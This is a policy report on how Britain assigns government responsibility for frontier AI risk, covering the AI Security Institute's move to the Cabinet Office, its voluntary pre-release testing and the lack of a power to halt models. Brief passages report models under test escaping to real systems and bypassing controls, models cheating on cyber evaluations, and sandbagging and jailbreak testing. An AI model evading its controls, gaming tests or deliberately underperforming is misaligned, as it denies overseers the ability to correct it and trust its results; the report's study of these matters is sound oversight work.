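# How the UK, the EU and China assign government ownership of frontier AI risk

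## What it means for a government to own a frontier AI risk

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are programs trained on huge quantities of text, images and computer code, and people can use them for almost any writing, programming or analysis task. With access to other software, they can also work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a frontier model in late 2026 but may not be one a year later.

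Official definitions differ on which models they cover. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power is presumed to carry extra duties. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. A definition by capability follows the danger more closely, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the definition covers it.

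Three dangers matter most in determining which public body is responsible. A frontier model can help with cyberattacks by finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. It can help people without scientific training pursue biological or chemical weapons by giving them some of the knowledge they used to lack. People may also lose control of a model, meaning that it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop or correct it in time.

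The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which summarises an assessment by independent experts. When attackers hit Britain's welfare department in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators were still at work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In 2025, several companies strengthened their safeguards because tests could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which draws on the same assessment, notes that it is uncertain how far this raises the danger, since making such a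 weapon has practical obstacles that advice does not remove.

On loss of control, the World Internet Conference cites incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which models under test reached real systems outside the test. Anthropic's models could do so because the test environment was badly configured, while OpenAI's model bypassed its controls. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, told Burnham that there is no known method for making a model consistently do what its developers intend.

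According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the experts' assessment classes cyberattacks and weapons as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. The difference matters in practice for governments because police and intelligence services exist to pursue people, and an attack has someone behind it. When an agent goes wrong by itself, there may be no culprit, only a product and the company that supplied it.

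### Why the risks fit existing departments badly

Governments divide their work by subject. A health ministry prepares for outbreaks, a cyber agency defends networks, a defence ministry monitors foreign armed forces, and an industry ministry encourages companies to build and sell new technology. A single model release can concern all of them at once. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the American and Chinese bureaucracies, describes this mismatch: "The technology is cross-domain, while the state remains organized by domain."

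A British announcement of October 2026 illustrates how ownership can be spread across government. Four bodies signed the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government; AISI; the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; and the department for digital policy and culture. Health, defence and the police did not sign, although they too would quickly have to respond to a biological weapon or a runaway AI agent.

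Most of the leading developers are American companies (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent is American), so a European government that wants to examine a new model before release depends on a foreign company, and at times on a foreign government. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The US government can also block access. According to the Asia Society, it used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Chinese regulators avoid much of this difficulty with China's own developers, who are under their jurisdiction, but they have no more control than the Europeans over what an American company builds.

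### The five tasks of ownership

British officials already talk about "risk ownership". Each serious danger in the country's classified national risk assessment has a lead government department, which must identify the risk and ensure that response and recovery plans exist. In its response to the Covid-19 public inquiry, the UK Government (2025) defended this model as a way to give "a clear line of accountability". Naming a lead department is only part of owning a frontier AI risk, however. The named public body must also have a duty to notice, assess, act on and answer for the risk, and the means to do so.

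This report divides ownership into five tasks to test whether a body has both the duty and the means: noticing a risk, assessing it, ordering action, responding to an emergency, and answering for the result. The test is the report's own and does not come from any statute. The Asia Society also uses five functions, but it includes diplomacy and industrial policy because it is studying whether Washington and Beijing can negotiate. The five tasks here cover a single risk from its discovery to the later argument about who was at fault. Different bodies can perform them, but someone must be responsible for each task, and someone must decide when those responsible disagree.

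Noticing means learning of a danger while there is still time to act. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in late 2026, would require serious attacks on essential services such as health, energy and water to be reported within 24 hours. Those reports would not necessarily cover a model that nearly caused harm, and Narayan said in October that ministers were still considering how to have near misses identified and reported. A World Internet Conference study of 24 countries found stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them, though it relied on public information and would have missed any secret channel.

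Assessing a risk means judging how serious it is, which takes specialists and access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. On 29 November, it wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks (AI Security Institute, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the letter's description of current safety methods as having "significant limitations".

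Ordering action means being able to make a company change, delay or withdraw a model even if it objects. In China, a developer of a foundational language model must complete a security assessment and register its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator. The Asia Society describes this registration as the main clearance for a generative AI service. In November, by contrast, Burnham asked the developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help.

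*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies and agencies may be able to coordinate substantially better, even without legal commitments, if they file their crisis plans in advance and can see where the plans clash. That seems plausible for companies that want to cooperate, but the power to give orders still matters when a company refuses a request.

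Responding to an emergency means taking charge once harm has begun. If an agent is deleting patient records in several hospitals, for example, someone must be able to get the supplier to cut it off, and someone must keep the hospitals running in the meantime. Mengesha points out that older safety regimes settle such roles before a crisis. International health rules require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, nuclear authorities share a standard scale for classifying accidents, and American infrastructure sectors each have a lead agency that convenes the operators. There is less time to learn from experience with AI than there was in those fields, and AI accidents are harder to categorise. When Narayan spoke in October, Britain's NCSC, AISI and digital and culture department were developing plans for what the government should do when agents cause serious harm.

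Answering for the result is the task scholars have studied longest. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it. The consequences must be possible, but they need not be legal or actually follow. A minister, for example, may have to resign. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to face a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice over allegations of nepotism and corruption. Burnham was performing this task when he took questions on AI from the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026.

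Bovens's definition allows the forum to be a superior as well as a parliament or a court, so officials in a one-party state can be accountable in his sense, even if only to their superiors and out of public view. Accountability also comes mostly after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also stresses. Expecting hard questions may make officials more careful beforehand, but it does not give them the staff or legal powers they lack.

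A body can do one of these tasks well and be unable to do the next. Suppose AISI's scientists find that a new model gives novices usable instructions for making a pathogen. They have assessed the risk and can report it to the developer and ministers, but nothing Narayan announced in October would let them stop the release. They could examine the model because ministers had secured access to it. If something went wrong, Parliament would question the prime minister or another minister. Even the November letter became public at Burnham's request.

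### How ownership fails

An ownership gap is a risk, or a task in handling it, for which these arrangements fail. In the simplest case, nobody is responsible for the risk. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself. This is more serious than an ordinary data breach but less serious than a catastrophe, and he finds that the developers' safety policies have no explicit trigger or procedure for it. A government that divides emergencies among departments could easily have the same gap in its plans.

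Elsewhere, a risk has many owners and no one to settle disagreements between them. The Asia Society sees this as a familiar pattern in China, where many institutions can claim a part in a question that touches many priorities "while ownership remains blurred". For instance, the public security ministry regulates the security of companies' networks, which overlaps with the CAC's authority over cyberspace. Overlap can be useful when one agency catches what another missed. But it leaves a gap when agencies disagree, for example over whether to release quickly or delay, and no one below the top leadership can decide.

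A named owner may also lack the power to act, as Britain learned from Covid-19. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the health department was in charge in the early days of the pandemic, but a pandemic also closes schools, borders and businesses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry highlighted how little a single department can do to coordinate and direct policy across government, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), a body that represents health service organisations. The inquiry therefore recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system, and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them.

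Ministers refused to go so far. The UK Government replied that the department with day-to-day responsibility for a risk understands it best and has the best relationships for dealing with it, and that the centre should support that department. In a June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office now co-leads on each whole-system risk with the lead department. This partly fixes the health department's weakness, but makes it unclear which of the two leaders prevails if they disagree. The prime minister has the final word and can move any crisis to a centrally led response. That may be enough in a slow emergency, but an AI incident that spreads in hours leaves little time to refer the question to the prime minister.

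An owner can also fail in the opposite way, by having power but too little knowledge. The Asia Society calls the general problem the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the ability to test a frontier model and the authority over it often belong to different people. A regulator that cannot test a model can still block a service, but it has to rely on the developer or outside testers to learn what the model can do. Outside testers can remedy this, and the CAC does work with technical bodies, but only if they have tested the right model and the regulator understands what they found.

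This failure seems common in the World Internet Conference's figures for 24 countries. More than half had stable arrangements for laws and for coordination between agencies, but only about a fifth had them for reducing risks, limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. Passing a law or naming a coordinator is quicker than building a team that can examine a frontier model.

The remedies also conflict, because moving responsibility for a risk to the centre of government brings it closer to those with authority but may take it further from the specialists. The UK, the EU and China have each settled this differently. The UK relies on a research institute at the centre of government, AISI, which moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The EU has a regulator inside the European Commission, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models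 under the AI Act. In China, several regulators share the work and the ruling Communist Party coordinates them. One of these regulators, the CAC, is itself the office of a party commission.

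## Britain's move of AI risk from the science department to the Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, when he was prime minister. His successor Keir Starmer's government renamed it in 2025, and in July 2026 the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it from the science department to the centre of government.

### From a taskforce to an institute

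Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023 by merging parts of the business and culture departments. Burnham abolished the department about a week after it published the official account of its responsibilities that gives this date (DSIT, 2026).

Sunak's government also set up a Foundation Model Taskforce to research the safety of large general-purpose models and help Britain exploit them. According to the announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had obtained Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and gave it an initial £100 million. Hogarth, its chair, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a research organisation inside DSIT. It became the AI Security Institute in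 February 2025, to mark a focus on crime and national security.

The institute kept close ties to Downing Street while it was in DSIT. Its founding director, Ollie Ilott, had worked in the prime minister's private office. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, and his official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both AISI and "AI opportunities" among his responsibilities. His replacement at AISI came from GCHQ, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Also in August 2025, a year before the reorganisation, Starmer made AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his adviser on AI. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*.

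### Where DSIT's work went

The innovation scholar Kattel recounts in *The Moving Ministry* (2026) that Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day in office. People familiar with the discussions told City AM that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office (*‘Phenomenal waste of time’*). The Cabinet Office gave an economic rationale in its fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), arguing that technology is the foundation of industry, culture and public services rather than a separate sector. Officials announced AISI's transfer in a passage about spreading AI through the civil service, and did not mention the dangers that AISI studies.

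The fact sheet divides the work among the Cabinet Office; the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport; and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

| Function | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Online safety and telecoms | DSIT | Culture department |
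| Government Digital Service (online public services) | DSIT | Culture department |
| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | Culture department |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Business department |
| Investment Security Unit | Cabinet Office | Business department |

The last row also matters for AI risk. The Investment Security Unit administers the National Security and Investment Act, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Under that Act, ministers can block a takeover that threatens national security. The Cabinet Office gave up this unit, which can help stop the sale of a sensitive company, and gained an institute that can examine a dangerous model but has no power to stop its release.

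AI policy is spread across all three departments. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reported that the business department would oversee AI adoption and preparedness along with frontier technologies, while the government's AI incubator, part of the Government Digital Service, went to the culture department. He judged AI the most fragmented area of technology policy after the reorganisation.

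Official confirmation came slowly. On 6 August, two weeks after the fact sheet, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee that oversaw DSIT, complained that the distribution of the department's teams "remains unconfirmed" by ministers (Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026)). On 30 November, the AI Security Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

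### Who holds cyber policy

The Cabinet Office left cyber policy out of the fact sheet, so it is harder to establish who took it over. In June 2025, Starmer moved responsibility for the cyber security of government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, where it joined the Government Digital Service (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). When Burnham broke up DSIT, cyber security moved with that service to the culture department, according to SC Magazine UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*. The culture department was also one of the four signatories of October's announcement on AI defences. It very probably now holds cyber policy, although the NCSC, which has the technical expertise, remains in GCHQ.

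This division separates two subjects that are becoming harder to tell apart. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The culture department handles policy on such attacks and GCHQ handles defence against them, but AISI, in the Cabinet Office, is best placed to judge what the attackers' model can do.

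Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that cyber security now belongs to the culture department, "where it doesn't feature in the name or the primary remit". Another industry executive, Jake Taylor, saw some logic in the move, since the department already deals with telecoms and other networks that attackers target. His argument is reasonable for rules that apply to companies but weaker for the government's own computers, because the culture department has little authority over larger departments.

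After the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and asked the department to arrange an expert-led review. The Prime Minister's Office said he had also asked the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Burnham was therefore turning to the Cabinet Office's most senior official 17 months after Starmer had moved government cyber security out of that office. Ministers also promised to review whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services.

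### The new chain of command

Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and Cabinet. The cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, leads it. It contains AISI and a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced the Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and promotes AI use across the public sector. Ministers again cited the vaccines taskforce as their model, but the new body's stated remit was to transform public services and increase growth. Unlike the 2023 taskforce, it had no safety research role.

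Several people have a claim to lead the Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office says the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, "will lead" it too, and the Taskforce reports to him and to Romeo. In August, Ilott became the director general in charge of it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This may work well while they agree, but the July announcements do not establish who would decide if, for example, Vallance wanted hospitals to adopt a new model quickly and AISI's directors thought it unsafe. They also do not establish whether AISI answers to the Taskforce or works alongside it.

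Narayan attends Cabinet without being a full member, and divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. In October, he described his seat as a sign that the government was determined to confront AI's risks as well as recognise its potential (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The seat lets him raise a danger with the whole Cabinet and argue for a new law, and he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In *After DSIT*, the Institute of Directors, a business organisation, welcomed his promotion but pointed out that he no longer has a dedicated department's budget and capacity to deliver.

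In September, Leung gave up her full-time jobs as the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer for personal reasons, and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce. The new posts let her represent AISI inside a body whose main purpose is growth, although she can only advise the Taskforce, not overrule it. Ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that they would appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister "in due course". Her departure from that role ended AISI's most direct personal link to the prime minister about two months after the reorganisation had brought the institute into his office.

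On 30 November Burnham added an AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs. By convention, a cabinet committee's decision binds all ministers as if the whole Cabinet had made it. The committee can therefore settle a dispute between the business department and AISI, or agree to put a bill before Parliament, which neither the Taskforce nor Narayan can do alone. It cannot order a company to withdraw a model unless existing law allows ministers to. The Prime Minister's Office described the committee's purpose as unlocking AI's opportunities while managing it safely. The announcement did not name the other members, set out the terms of reference or specify whether AISI would attend.

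### The letter of 29 November

The new arrangement faced its first serious test when AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. Some of their evidence came from AISI's own measurements, which had shown that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. Woollacott reports that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

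De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Their main conclusion, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this "highly uncertain". They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way. In that case, a government that waited for such evidence before deciding who can give orders to developers would decide too late.

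Burnham had probably heard of this before the letter. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, and his office said his views also drew on recent conversations with AISI. On Monday 30 November he had the letter published and quoted its conclusion to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees. He sent the committee a letter of his own the same day (Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

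Apart from the AI Cabinet Committee, Burnham's response was mostly international. He called for agreement on four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other governments. The recent Budget had already provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

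The letter reached the prime minister within a day, and he responded with publicity, diplomacy and a committee, none of which obliged a developer to do anything. Burnham's first principle requires that people be able to "step in" when an AI system goes wrong, but he did not propose a law that would let a British minister or regulator do so.

### What AISI gained from the move

The strongest argument for the move is that the centre of government can make other departments act. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's otherwise critical article for the Institute for Government, a think tank, concedes that DSIT struggled at first to influence other departments. According to Ball, the Government Digital Service could make reluctant departments modernise in its early years because it had the Cabinet Office behind it. *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other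 departments, committee chair warns* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Onwurah's committee concluded the government's digital centre should have been in the Cabinet Office rather than DSIT. If the same holds for AISI, the health and defence ministries should find its warnings harder to ignore.

There is little evidence yet that they do. The review of cyber defences shows that the prime minister and cabinet secretary can direct every department, but they could have done that if AISI had stayed in DSIT. Better evidence would be a case in which a department changed its plans because of AISI's findings, and Burnham's November announcements do not include one.

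Burnham's quick response to AISI is some evidence for giving it direct access to the prime minister, but he might have reacted in the same way to a letter from an institute in DSIT. AISI's directors wrote to him on a Sunday, and by Monday afternoon he was using their words in Parliament. However, Hogarth in 2023 and Leung in 2025 had also reported directly to the prime minister. Burnham had other reasons to listen too, since he was dealing with an attack on a government department. The Straits Times reports that he called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since July.

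The clearest change is that AISI no longer reports to the prime minister through a technology secretary. This could matter when AISI gives a warning that the industry doesn't welcome, because a technology secretary is also responsible for helping technology companies grow. But the AI Taskforce, which is now in the same office as AISI, has a similar interest in growth, so the conflict between promoting AI and restraining it remains.

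### What the move cost

Critics mainly expected disruption. Dunlop writes that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity and the alignment of salaries. Kattel cites an earlier estimate by the same think tank that puts the direct cost of a new department or a typical merger at about £15 million, with the true cost probably much higher. Neither figure is an estimate for the break-up of DSIT. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Onwurah's committee had already found that moving the Government Digital Service into DSIT in 2024 caused delays that "hamstrung" the government's digital plans.

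Two technology industry bodies, techUK and the Startup Coalition, warned Burnham that breaking up DSIT's work, including AISI's, would slow progress, according to DIGIT. AISI seems to have avoided the worst of the slowdown. By October it was testing Google's newest model, and Narayan was announcing its first contribution to international standards discussions. One likely reason is that AISI moved as a whole, while ministers split the rest of DSIT among three departments. Cyber regulation may be more exposed to delay. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned that the reorganisation could further delay the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's rules, which were already not expected to take full effect until about 2029.

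The scattering of technology policy is a more lasting problem. DSIT could consider AI together with digital government and other new technologies. The IoD asks who now "has the authority to resolve competing priorities". For more than four months that was, in practice, the prime minister, if a dispute reached him. The AI Cabinet Committee is a better arrangement because it gives ministers a regular place to settle such disputes. Burnham's need to create it suggests that the July arrangement had not provided one.

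Dunlop also doubts that the centre is good at running things, and recalls that the Government Digital Service struggled to carry out digital reform from the Cabinet Office. Ball, however, describes the service's early success there. Both accounts can be true if the Cabinet Office could force departments to accept change but was less able to do the long work of rebuilding their systems. AISI needs to recruit scientists and run experiments, which is more like that long work than like coordinating ministers. Officials announced that AISI would move into the Cabinet Office, but in the same fact sheet they announced a new agency to run services such as recruitment and pensions at arm's length from the centre.

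### Dependence on one prime minister

A British prime minister can easily create, move or close a department. Kattel points out that in much of continental Europe such changes are anchored in law and can take years. DSIT lasted less than three and a half years. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach* (2026) argues that the new centre of government will outlast the present administration only if ministers give it a clear and lasting purpose. Burnham set up the Taskforce and the AI Cabinet Committee by announcement, and a successor could abolish them the same way.

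The purpose has already changed under Burnham. In July few of his priorities seemed to involve technology, and he set up the Taskforce to pursue growth. By October, Narayan was describing the safety of the British public as his "non-negotiable priority", and at the end of November Burnham took personal charge of the subject. Frontier AI risk has a more powerful owner than it had in DSIT, largely because the prime minister has become worried about it. A technology secretary would have had to keep working on AI because it was a large part of the job, but a war, a financial crisis or an election can draw a prime minister away from it.

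## What the AI Security Institute can do, and its links to the security agencies

AISI cannot give companies orders, so its influence depends on what its tests find and whether developers cooperate. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to the last annual report of its former department, DSIT (2026). Its technical team had more than 100 people by then, while in May 2024 it had reported having more than 30 researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call these staff AISI's most critical asset and note that the government pays them less than private companies would. Some have left, including former chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, who by October 2026 was chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation he co-founded.

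AISI's own budget is unclear. November's Budget included £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of either sum would go to AISI.

### How an evaluation works

AISI needs the developer's consent to evaluate an unreleased model. DSIT recorded that AISI had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers", and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

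AISI doesn't need an agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. In mid-2026 it found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But AISI can download such a model only when everyone else can, so its findings come too late to keep the model out of circulation.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, agent behaviour, the strength of safeguards, loss of control and effects on society. In the cyber tests, a model attempts short hacking puzzles and then a simulated attack with many steps. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks. To test safeguards, AISI's staff try to make a model answer requests that it should refuse, and in February they published an automated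 method that defeated even the best-defended systems. For loss of control, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which a model attempts simplified versions of two worrying tasks: doing AI research and copying itself onto other computers.

These tests can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they are less reliable for showing that it can't. AISI found in 2026 that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low score may only reflect a tight limit on that power. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also studied how to detect models that deliberately perform badly.

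AISI gives its findings to the developer, "national security partners" and its counterparts abroad, according to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). It also shares them with departments that protect critical infrastructure, and publishes some of them. If the findings are alarming, the usual next step is for the developer to fix the problem. Narayan told Parliament in March that, before releasing their models, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed "a large number" of the vulnerabilities AISI found (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say whether any company had released a model with a flaw that AISI wanted fixed.

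If a developer disagreed with AISI, the institute could warn ministers, who could then press the company or warn the public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department in the House of Commons, considered this case in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

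### Which regulators could act on a finding

Britain regulates AI mainly through the bodies that already oversee particular industries and uses. The government's factsheet does not list these regulators among the recipients of AISI's findings, so the table below is an inference from their general responsibilities.

| What AISI might find | Who could act | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot produces illegal content | Ofcom, the communications regulator | A service covered by the Online Safety Act |
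| A model reveals personal data | The data protection regulator | The company handling the data |
| A model makes a medical device unsafe | The medicines and devices regulator | The device's manufacturer |
| A model makes a bank's decisions unreliable | The financial regulators | The bank |
| A model gives usable instructions for a pathogen | No regulator with a clear power | |
| A model evades its developer's controls before release | No regulator with a clear power | |

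The regulators are strongest where a model is part of a product or service, and weakest on the dangers AISI was set up to study. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment and weak controls on how companies use models internally before release.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

Voluntary access failed its first serious test in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026)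 described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

A senior American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. By that reasoning, early access helps with defence as well as safety research, because a government that sees a model first can repair the weaknesses in its systems that the model could be used to exploit. Britain presumably wants early access partly for the same reason.

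The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. AISI kept working during that time and published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. But it had no right to the models it was missing, and British ministers could only negotiate. The American request was not a legal order, but Anthropic appears to have followed it.

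### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and that year's King's Speech made a similar commitment, but the government has not introduced a bill. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by mid-October, and its focus on such content makes it an unlikely basis for controlling a model that helps with cyberattacks or weapons.

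Pressure for a law grew over the autumn. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, Parliament's human rights committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, in reply that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the independent checks he wanted other countries to agree to might involve experts working inside developers' laboratories.

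The main argument for statutory powers is that a company can withdraw its cooperation when the government needs it most. A developer with a worrying model has more reason to keep testers out than one with a harmless model. Voluntary arrangements can also let a company influence what the public learns. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about its use of AI in safety work. That evaluator was not AISI, but AISI also depends on developers' consent.

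Opponents of compulsion fear that AISI would lose companies' trust. Companies currently let AISI test unfinished models and discuss weaknesses with its researchers. If the same researchers could have a release blocked, companies might send lawyers to the meetings and share only what the law required. They might also launch later in Britain than elsewhere. The flaws that companies have fixed before release are evidence that cooperation works, but weaker evidence that compulsion would end it, because developers also want help finding flaws that could embarrass them.

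Another difficulty is that most leading developers are based abroad. A British access law would not have settled the September dispute, because Anthropic would still have had to choose between a British duty and an American request. A company in that position would probably side with the government of the country where it is based.

A power to block a model's release in Britain would be easier to enforce than a right to test the model beforehand, because a company that wants British customers has to follow British law wherever it trained the model. Parliament could give this power to a minister or regulator and leave AISI as the expert adviser. That would preserve some of developers' trust in AISI, though they would know that its findings could lead to an order. The power would do little about open-weight models, which people could still download from abroad, or about accidents inside a foreign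 laboratory.

### What passes between AISI and the security agencies

AISI's best-documented security link is with the NCSC. The two have published joint work on reporting weaknesses in AI safeguards, and AISI has shared research with the NCSC on how defenders can use frontier models. AISI has also used the NCSC's guidance to secure its own test systems. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament in September, says AISI will supply evidence as the government considers whether its cyber security rules should cover autonomous AI more clearly.

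The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, became a partner of AISI in February 2025. Ministers said it would help AISI assess the risks of frontier AI, but gave few details. No title or summary in AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 mentions Dstl. The Defence Investment Plan has since provided £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not tell Parliament which bodies would run them.

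The Home Office works with AISI through a joint criminal misuse team, which UK ministers announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The team studies how criminals could use AI, including to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI has published its approach to preventing such images, and a method for measuring how much a model can help with fraud and cybercrime. It has not said whether the team uses evidence from police investigations.

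The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a staffing link to the security agencies, having recruited its interim director, Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ in 2025. One appointment does not show that the agencies supply many of its staff. AISI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford when it describes its senior recruits.

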